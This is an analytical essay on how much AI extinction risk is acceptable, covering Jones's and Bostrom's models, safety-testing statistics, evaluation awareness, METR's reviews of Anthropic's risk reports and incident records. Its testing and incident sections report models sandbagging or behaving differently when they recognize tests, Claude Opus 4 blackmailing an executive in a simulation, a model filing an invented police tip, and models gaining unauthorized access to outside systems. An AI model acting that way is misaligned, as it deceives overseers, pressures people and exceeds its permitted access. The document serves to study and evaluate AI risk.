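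Jones also considers an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. The cutoff rises only to 7.1% for γ = 2 and 2.6% for γ = 3, because most of the possible value is already available without AI. With γ at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values above 1. But researchers mostly estimate γ from choices over ordinary sums of money, which provide little evidence of how people would value a 55-fold rise in living standards.

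### Where the 33% figure comes from

In a simpler version of the model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should keep running it until a year of life is worth 10 times yearly consumption, because 10 is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. The multiple is 6 today and rises as people get richer.

With logarithmic utility, society should stop using AI after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With relative risk aversion (γ) of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk is about 4%. With γ = 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of about 2%.

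These results depend heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, below today's multiple of 6, so society should never start the AI, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says both yearly risks are made up.

In slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones summarizes the earlier findings as a 33% risk with logarithmic utility and 2% or less with γ at 2 or 3. The 2023 version gives 4% to 5% for γ = 2, so "2% or less" fits only γ = 3. Even 1.9% is nearly two million times Russell's limit.

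### When AI also lowers the death rate

The cautious results change if AI also helps people live longer. Jones considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
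| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra consumption adds little to the life of someone who is already well off, but an extra year of good life keeps its full value. A person who cares only about staying alive has no reason to treat death from AI differently from death from cancer, so a lower risk of one can offset a higher risk of the other. In Jones's formula, longer lives account for nearly all of the increase in the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk. If AI halved the death rate without raising growth, the cutoff at γ = 2 would still be 26%.

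Jones offers no evidence for the halving, only the reasonable idea that an AI able to produce 10% growth would also produce medical advances. The model also assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. Both assumptions affect the answer far more than the growth rate does.

### Bostrom's 97%

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats longer life as the central benefit of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

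The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have a yearly chance of death of about 0.07%. If superintelligence gave everyone that death rate permanently, people would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. Launching immediately, compared with never launching, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97.1%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cutoff is 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, it is 33%.

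*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* labels these cutoffs "acceptable AI-risk" in its tables. But in the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replies to a critic that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that launching raises life expectancy when the risk is below that level. It leaves out how the gains are spread among people, the possibility that a person's thousandth year is worth less to them than their fiftieth, and the option of launching later, when the system may be safer.

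### How long to wait

Bostrom's fuller models add that option. Let p be the current risk of extinction at launch, and let safety research reduce it at a rate r. Waiting a little longer lowers the risk by rp per year. But people have a yearly chance m₀ of dying before the launch (1 in 40), and those who die lose a 1 − p chance of a very long life. After a successful launch they would still face a small yearly chance of death, m₁ (1 in 1,400). The best moment to launch is when the gain from waiting has fallen to the size of the loss:

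rp = m₀(1 − p) − m₁

If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk falls to about 19%. That means waiting eight months for a system that starts at 20% and more than nine years for one that starts at 50%. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 3%. If it removes only 1% a year, launching is justified at 69%, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the reduction in risk.

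The table gives Bostrom's best delays. The figures in parentheses are calculated with an added discount rate of 3% a year, for people who care less about benefits the further off they are.

| Risk removed per year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (none) | None (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
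| 50% | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's formula gives a cutoff of 44% instead of 97%, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. If life after the launch is twice as good, the cutoff rises to 72%.

A more detailed version assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, this research cuts risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause is then usually a few months or a little over a year. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developing the system quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment.

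A pause is plausibly most useful when there is a real system to examine. The exact pause lengths are less informative, because the two most common answers in the tables, 3.6 months and 1.3 years, are the times at which Bostrom assumed the fast research would end.

Bostrom also considers a developer who runs safety tests during the pause and uses the results to decide whether to launch or keep waiting. This policy does better than any fixed launch date in all eight scenarios, but by less than 4%, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and weak.

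### People who are not yet born

Bostrom's calculations count only people alive today. This is the most disputed premise, and it largely determines how long to wait.

A 2.5% yearly death rate makes waiting dangerous for people alive today, but it does not threaten humanity's survival, because new people are born. Someone who wants to maximize humanity's chance of survival would compare the risk from AI with the chance that something else causes extinction during the delay. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year (an invented figure) and research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. By the same reasoning, this person would wait until the AI risk is just under 1%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes 29 years instead of eight months. Bostrom acknowledges that earlier work from this perspective, including a 2003 paper of his own, found that even very long delays could be justified.

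Even a small concern for future people lengthens the optimal delay considerably. In the online discussion, one reader recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, this would lower the chance of extinction from about 19% to 6%, and people now alive could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

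In defense, Bostrom argues that ethics is complicated and that it helps to work out one part at a time. The interests of existing people might be one of several considerations in a sensible decision. Bostrom adds that governments already behave more as if they served current citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live. Critics in the same discussion reply that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive led a happy life. The critics seem right that most people care about humanity's survival for its own sake, but it is less clear how much they would give up for it. Others cite falling birth rates and weak climate policies in Bostrom's favor, but these are only indirect evidence.

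Jones's planner counts future people, though at a discount. If AI brings only wealth, the cutoff falls toward zero as the discount rate does, because even infinite consumption adds limited value to each life, while extinction destroys an endless number of lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses. In Jones's example with very low discounting, the planner would accept a risk above 90%, even at γ = 3.

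That reversal happens because births stay constant while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. Jones gives another example without permanent growth, in which doubling the length of life doubles the number of people alive at any time and justifies a risk of up to 50%. Both examples assume that nothing except AI will ever lengthen life. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same in 200 years, AI would bring the benefit forward by only 200 years, a tiny part of a very long future. The cutoff for someone who doesn't discount the future would then be close to zero again.

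### How much better life could get

Jones's low cutoffs depend on the assumption that there is a limit to how good a year can be, while Bostrom's high cutoffs assume that the value of additional years has either no limit or a very high one.

Bostrom allows for some decline in the value of extra years. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which suggests that they consider 80 years less than twice as good as 40. Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26 for length of life, taken from health economics. Without discounting, this makes 80 certain years about 1.7 times as good as 40, but 1,400 years are about 14 times as good, so the cutoff falls only from 97% to 93%. If 1,400 years were at most three times as good as 40, the cutoff would be at most 67%. Nobody has experienced a life that long, so we can't tell from the surveys behind the 0.26 figure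 how much better it would be.

Many people might never get the treatment. If life expectancy rose to 1,400 years for a third of the world's population and stayed at 40 for the rest, the average after a successful launch would be about 493 years and the cutoff would still be 92%. But two-thirds of humanity would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Hansson's objection to ordinary risk-benefit analysis, that one person's gain doesn't justify exposing another to risk, applies fully here.

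The formula also treats extinction as the worst outcome. Some of Bostrom's readers object that AI could leave many people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it, which might be worse than death. Any substantial chance of that would lower the cutoff, but neither model includes it.

### What a delay could bring

The best delay depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that rate. As the assumed rate rises from 1% to 50% a year, the highest risk at which Bostrom's model favors a launch falls from 69% to 3%. A developer who wants to launch soon could justify doing so by claiming either that the risk is already low or that further research would barely reduce it.

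Medicine could also improve during a delay without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would considerably change the best time to launch. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most people now alive would live to benefit. Bostrom thinks large reductions in mortality are unlikely to come quickly, partly because new treatments need long clinical trials. But he never estimates the probability of a medical breakthrough, though he models many rates of safety progress in detail. This is a serious omission, because specialized AI for drug research might deliver part of the benefit with much less of the danger.

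Jones's model has no option to wait for a safer system, although Jones says that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added that option. In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error in the original results and found that, with the error corrected, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

A real pause may also work less well than a modelled one. Bostrom lists ways it could backfire, such as moving development into secret or military programs, or becoming an unintended permanent ban. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they bear less on how much risk would be acceptable at the end of it.

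### Who agrees to the risk

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he considers consent from a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum before anyone launches superintelligence.

Häggström also thinks Bostrom measures the wrong thing. The models add up years of healthy life, but most people have other preferences, such as wanting humanity to continue. Häggström expects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but asking people that question would test what they want more directly than calculating life expectancy does. Häggström rejects going ahead anyway on the grounds that people misunderstand their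 own interests, because that would be a form of paternalism.

Finally, Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for speed while leaving himself room to disown the conclusion by pointing to the paper's narrow premises. Häggström worries that policymakers and AI executives will remember the conclusion without the premises.

Bostrom answered similar criticisms from readers of the online version. He says that the patient in the surgery comparison presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still analyze the options to inform it. In his view, who should decide about AI is separate from how each choice would affect people's interests. This is a fair defense of the calculation but a weaker defense of the surgery comparison, because a patient who chooses an operation risks one life, while a company that launches superintelligence would risk everyone's.

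In these models, the acceptable risk depends on how long a person has left to live, which makes consent difficult to replace with an average. Under Bostrom's formula, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch and would accept any risk up to 48%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait four years, until the risk is 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favors an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

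The acceptable risk also depends on income. In Jones's version with a 2% yearly risk, a person with average American consumption of $40,000 should refuse to start the AI. With logarithmic utility, someone who consumes less than about $15,000 should want to start it. A single worldwide threshold would therefore be too permissive for some people and too strict for others, and both groups could reasonably object. A majority vote would not solve this problem, but it would show how many people are on each side.

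### What governments could spend on reducing the risk

Counting only present people does not have to lead to accepting high risks. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023) argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing disasters such as nuclear wars, pandemics and AI catastrophes. They contrast this with longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter greatly. They argue that democratic governments cannot base their policy on a prominent longtermist argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction.

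A longtermist can reply that we can consider human extinction especially bad, and worth much extra effort to prevent, without demanding extreme sacrifices. But governments can act without settling this question. At $10 million per statistical life, a 0.01 percentage point reduction in the chance that all 340 million Americans die is worth about $340 billion, without counting people abroad or people not yet born.

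Jones's 2025 paper applies the same reasoning to AI. To avoid a 1% chance of death, an American should be willing to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people.

How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction over ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, although it is zero in a third of them because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.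 If people also care moderately about the next generations, the average rises to 18.4%.

The 15.8% figure fails a simple check. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000. The error seems to come from comparing spending over a ten-year period with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. This overvalues life about tenfold relative to the spending, and the simulations appear to have the same problem.

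Jones's more modest conclusion, suggested in the slides, is that spending $100 billion a year on safety research would be straightforward to justify, and this is much easier to defend. The sum is about a third of 1% of American GDP, or roughly $300 per person, and a year of it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of death by 0.003 percentage points. Whether safety research can do that is uncertain, but it is a far lower bar than the baseline's.

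Someone who accepts Bostrom's premises should want to spend even more on reducing extinction risk before the launch. If success would give everyone another 1,400 years, each percentage point of risk removed adds 14 years to the life expectancy of every person alive.

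## What testing can show about rare harm

A developer that accepts a limit on the probability of harm still has to show that its system stays within that limit. The usual evidence is a series of tests without a failure. This is good evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence against rare ones. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row.

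### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the failure rate at which a clean run becomes surprising, set this chance at 5% and take logarithms. The result is n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in a medical journal in 1983. It also gives the number of clean trials needed to support a given limit:

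| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | About 3 billion flight hours, or 342,000 years |

These are minimums. If one failure occurs during the test, a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

The trials must also be counted in the same unit as the limit. If regulators allowed a model a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, showing directly that it met the limit would take about 3,000 years of operation without a disaster. A limit per request is easier to test but can be less strict than it looks. At one failure in a million, a model that receives 100 million dangerous requests a year would still fail about 100 times a year.

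### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

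Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. At the more than 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier, they would have passed 275 million in early July. But that distance is enough only if nobody died, and Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The formula also assumes that the system never changes, but Waymo's software has changed over the years, so the early miles are weaker evidence about the current cars.

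The same record is much more informative about lesser harms. Waymo's cars have had about 180 crashes with injuries, enough to estimate the rate of such crashes to within 15%. They have had only three serious crashes, so the true rate of those could plausibly be three times the observed one, but even that would be far below the human rate.

### From a clean result to a release decision

The probability that a system is safe depends partly on how probable that was before the test, so the rule of three alone can't give it. Kaur therefore uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds.

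Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to a share p of test prompts, and a safe one to half that share. The likelihood ratio of n clean results is

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model would fail on 1% of them, a result with no failures cuts the odds that the model is unsafe about 14-fold, so a developer that started at 50% should lower the chance to about 7%. If an unsafe model would fail on only 0.1%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%.

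A single harmful answer in testing can be evidence that a model is safe. In 520 prompts, an unsafe model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average and a safe one two or three times, so one failure is more likely to come from the safe model.

A developer can use the loss ratio to calculate how large a clean test must be. With the earlier loss ratio of 100 and even starting odds, the test must cut the odds a hundredfold, which requires roughly (ln 100)/(p/2) prompts. The table compares Kaur's exact figures with the number of prompts needed to bound the harm rate at p with 95% confidence.

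| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Clean prompts to cut the odds 100-fold | Clean prompts for the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 921,028 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is more than the 915 needed in the first row, but far too few to meet the hundredfold standard at lower rates.

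The minimum number of prompts depends on how likely the developer thinks the model is to be unsafe before testing, and on what counts as safe. At the 0.01% rate, a developer that starts from a 5% chance that the model is unsafe needs about 33,000 prompts, compared with 92,097 for one that starts from 50%. Both figures count a model as safe if it has half the unsafe rate, which is generous because such a model would still do half the harm. If a safe model must have a tenth of the unsafe rate, the two are easier to tell apart, and about 51,000 prompts are enough from a 50% starting chance. With either change, the required number still grows tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer.

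Kaur assumes a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. With that many prompts, a clean result cannot cut the odds a hundredfold if the harm rate is below about 1 in 11,000. AI models can now write test prompts by the million, but those prompts are unlikely to be independent, so they may not raise this limit.

### When test prompts resemble each other

Testers often write many versions of the same request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new kind of request. Statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size:

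effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts in each family of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. For 3,000 prompts in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the test is worth about 880 independent prompts. By the rule of three, a clean result then supports a limit of about 1 in 290, instead of the 1 in 1,000 it would support if all 3,000 prompts were independent. Kaur notes that using the effective size this way is an approximation.

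Writing more versions soon stops helping. With 100 families and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample cannot exceed 100/0.1, or 1,000, even if the developer runs a million prompts.

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly creates a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model, which Kaur discusses, lists four harmful results among 328 prompts. But testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful. The report doesn't give the total number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

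A large and varied test can still cover the wrong requests. Kaur compared two public test suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This mismatch matters less for deliberate attacks, which the tests are meant to imitate, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the tests with.

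Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer trials because they look for weaknesses instead of sampling requests. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, about as much as after 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. But if the same experts would break 85% of safe models, their failure cuts the odds only 1.5-fold. A company that cites a failed attack as evidence of safety should report how often the same attack succeeds against a model known to be unsafe and against one known to be acceptable. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models known to be unsafe but almost never publish how often attacks on them succeed.

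### Models that recognize a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1% in use and a safe one 0.5%. If the unsafe model recognizes half of the test prompts as tests and never misbehaves on them, its harm rate in testing is also 0.5%. Both models are then equally likely to produce a clean result, so a clean result can't help distinguish them, however many prompts the test has. If the unsafe model recognizes more than half of the prompts, it is more likely than the safe one to produce a clean result.

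Recognizing a test has this effect only if it changes the model's behavior, and Anthropic has found that it sometimes does. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports the company's warning that its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. The models might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which would make them seem safely below a capability threshold. Anthropic is working on more realistic tests but acknowledges that its measures of recognition are imperfect.

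A test can also lose value as models learn about it. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. By May 2026, several later models had scored zero on the original test, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the results. The improvement may well be real, since Anthropic had changed its training, but the score alone cannot show how much of it would carry over to an unfamiliar situation.

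### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The evaluation group METR had to judge evidence with these weaknesses when it reviewed Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

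Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, a view they based mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would probably produce a "low" rating even if the risk were higher, the rating is weak evidence. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

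Limited ability is a good reason to expect little harm, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is not dangerous in that way, whatever its aims. But this reason stops applying as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on it for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's much more capable mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

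Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review, METR had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

Better access would solve only part of the problem. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

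### What incidents can reveal

Records of actual incidents can expose failures that nobody thought to test for. Exame reports that during an Anthropic evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to create and run examples of how to use web pages. It found a real page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip to the police. The tip ended up in a spam filter. The instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms.

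Incident data are less useful for estimating how often failures occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which happened in January but was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

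Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. Three in 141,000 is about 1 in 47,000, more than 2,500 times as high. Neither rate is a good guide to ordinary use, but the second is probably the better guide to what these models do when a hacking test accidentally gives them access to real targets, because most of the other transcripts offered no such opportunity.

The scan also depended on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged, so it may have missed misconduct that Claude does not recognize. Safeguards can also fail undetected. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions that a gap in the company's filters for chemical and biological requests went unnoticed for 11 months.

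### Causal arguments and safety cases

Aircraft makers can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by analyzing what would have to go wrong, instead of flying for 342,000 years. Suppose a dangerous failure requires two independent parts to break in the same hour, and each breaks less than once in 32,000 hours. The combined rate is then below one in a billion, and testing each part takes about 96,000 hours without a failure, compared with 3 billion for the whole system. This reduction depends entirely on the claim that the parts fail independently, which the engineers must support by other means.

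For AI, the most convincing causal arguments do not depend on the model behaving well. A model with no internet connection cannot attack a company over the internet, even if it recognizes every test. Someone still has to check that there is no connection. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

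A safety case combines such arguments with test results and incident data. It divides the overall conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready and treats its crash statistics as a later check. This follows the advice of Kalra and Paddock, who concluded that companies would need methods besides test-driving and that regulations should adapt as evidence accumulates.

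The structure of a safety case helps reviewers find the claims that matter most. Three pieces of evidence that each cut the odds of danger fivefold cut them 125-fold together, but only if they are independent. If all three assume that the model cannot recognize a test, an error in that assumption can invalidate them all. Kaur suggests calculating the most that each piece of evidence could contribute and rejecting any safety case that claims more confidence than its evidence can jointly provide. Kaur is not sure this would work in practice, since real safety cases mix numbers with qualitative judgments.

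For some claims, there is also no natural number of tests to run. The seventh of Anthropic's eight claims is that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Tests that find no problems with the listed threats cannot establish this, and a reviewer who wants to challenge the claim has to think of a threat that the analysis missed.

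## Deciding when the probability is unknown

When neither tests nor past accidents can provide a probability of disaster, decision-makers usually ask experts, whose answers differ widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, while a group of skeptics put it at 0.1%. A developer with a break-even probability of 1% would withhold a system under the first estimate and release it under the second.

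### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

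The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to about 12% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, but no risk fell below 5%.

These figures are so high partly because the definition is broad. At $10 million per statistical life, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They did not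 ask respondents for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and adding the 24 figures would not give it because the risks overlap.

The choice of respondents can matter as much as the definition. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% for a nearly identical question put to the audience at a Harvard event. Even among the researchers, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median.

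### The case against such numbers

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, are skeptical of attempts to put a probability on AI doom. They want analysts to trace how each disaster would happen and examine the assumptions involved, which in their experience usually makes new risks look more like old ones. They point out that the most alarming incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits, and they think people have extrapolated from those tests far beyond what anyone has observed. They accept that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, and they think the debate should focus on that instead of extinction.

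Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more technical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that forecasters cannot estimate the probability of extinction caused by AI from past cases, because nothing similar has happened, or derive it from theory, because no adequate theory exists.

Both are good reasons to distrust any single figure. But a developer still has to choose, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that there is no alternative to using rough probabilities when doing nothing is also an option.

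### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment that separates ambiguity from risk with known odds. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. But most would also rather win if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

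No set of probabilities fits both answers. The first answer implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies the opposite, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets in that question. Both popular bets have known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

Lohn shows how a single probability can hide ambiguity. In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. If you assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, you will estimate one in three.

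Two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% may know very different amounts. One may have strong evidence on both sides, while the other has very little evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe. Lohn therefore recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

### Four rules for the same release

Suppose that releasing a safe system gains 1 unit and releasing a flawed one loses 99. Assume for now that waiting is worth zero. If p is the probability that the system is flawed, the expected value of release is 1 − 100p, so release breaks even at p = 1%. Credible estimates of p run from 0.1% to 10%, so the expected value of release could be anywhere from 0.9 to −9 units.

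The simplest rule is to average the estimates. If the developer gives 95% of the weight to the low estimate and 5% to the high one, the average is about 0.6% and release is worth 0.4 units. If it weights them equally, the average is about 5% and release is worth −4. The decision changes when the weight on the high estimate passes one in 11. If either estimate might be right, the expected loss depends on this ordinary average, though some forecasters prefer a geometric mean, which here would be exactly 1% with equal weights.

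Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the theory of a worst-case rule in 1989. Under this rule, the developer calculates each option's expected value under every credible probability and judges the option by the lowest result. Release scores −9, so the developer waits. The rule needs no weights, but its result depends on which estimates count as credible. A developer could get approval by excluding pessimistic estimates, and an opponent could block almost any release by adding one.

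In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best. The arithmetic in this example is the same as for averaging, so release again passes only if the worst case gets less than one-eleventh of the weight. Here, though, the developer sets the weight by how cautious it wants to be rather than by how likely it thinks the high estimate is to be right.

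Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji separated those two judgments in 2005. Their rule, called smooth ambiguity aversion, keeps the weights on the estimates but counts bad results more heavily than good ones. With the 95% and 5% weights, one version of it values release at

−(1/a) × ln(0.95e^(−0.9a) + 0.05e^(9a))

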